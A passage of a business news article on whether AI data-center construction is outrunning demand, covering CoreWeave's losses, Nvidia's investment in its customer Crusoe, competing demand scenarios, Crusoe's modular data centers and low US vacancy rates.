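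Revenue growth makes the losses less worrying. A company can reasonably lose money while it builds capacity for customers it expects in two years. The danger is that developers are relying on forecasts that go far beyond any sales visible today, because data centers take years to build and leases often last 15 years.

Companies that rent out computing face a similar problem. CoreWeave reported in November 2025 that its quarterly sales had risen from $583 million to nearly $1.4 billion in a year, but that it had still lost $110 million. Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, estimated its operating profit at about 4% of sales, less than half of what it owed in interest. Customers wanted the computing but were not yet paying enough to cover the cost of providing it.

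Nvidia sells the chips that fill many of Crusoe's data centers, and it also invested in Crusoe's September round. Privorotsky called this kind of circularity increasingly hard to ignore. When a supplier helps fund its customers, their orders are a less reliable sign of independent demand. SemiAnalysis, whose researchers have argued that reports of canceled data centers are exaggerated, invested in the same round, so it has a financial interest in the question.

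In Privorotsky's pessimistic scenario, many valuable tasks can run on existing hardware, perhaps using cheaper, open models on local machines. Demand would then arrive later than share prices imply. In the optimistic scenario, AI spreads so widely that the world needs more of everything, including data centers, memory, power and networks. Both could be partly right, because cheaper AI often leads people to use more of it.

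Even if total demand keeps growing, it may not be for campuses as large as Cheyenne. Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that answering users' requests takes far fewer chips than training a model, and that doing it from a site like Abilene "can be a bit of overkill". Crusoe plans to use a factory outside Denver to make up to a gigawatt a year of small modular data centers, which it can truck to places with spare power. Lochmiller's argument helps Crusoe sell these modular centers, but it is awkward for a company with several huge campuses under construction.

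Tenants have taken nearly all the finished data center space in the main US markets, where CBRE puts the vacancy rate at 1.4%. But low vacancy doesn't show whether AI companies will earn enough to keep paying, because a tenant can lease a building and still lose money on what it does there. Shortages of turbines, chips and grid connections limit how much developers can finish each year, so if they are building too much, it may not become obvious until the campuses now under construction open. Google's campus in Cheyenne won't reach full power until about 2030.
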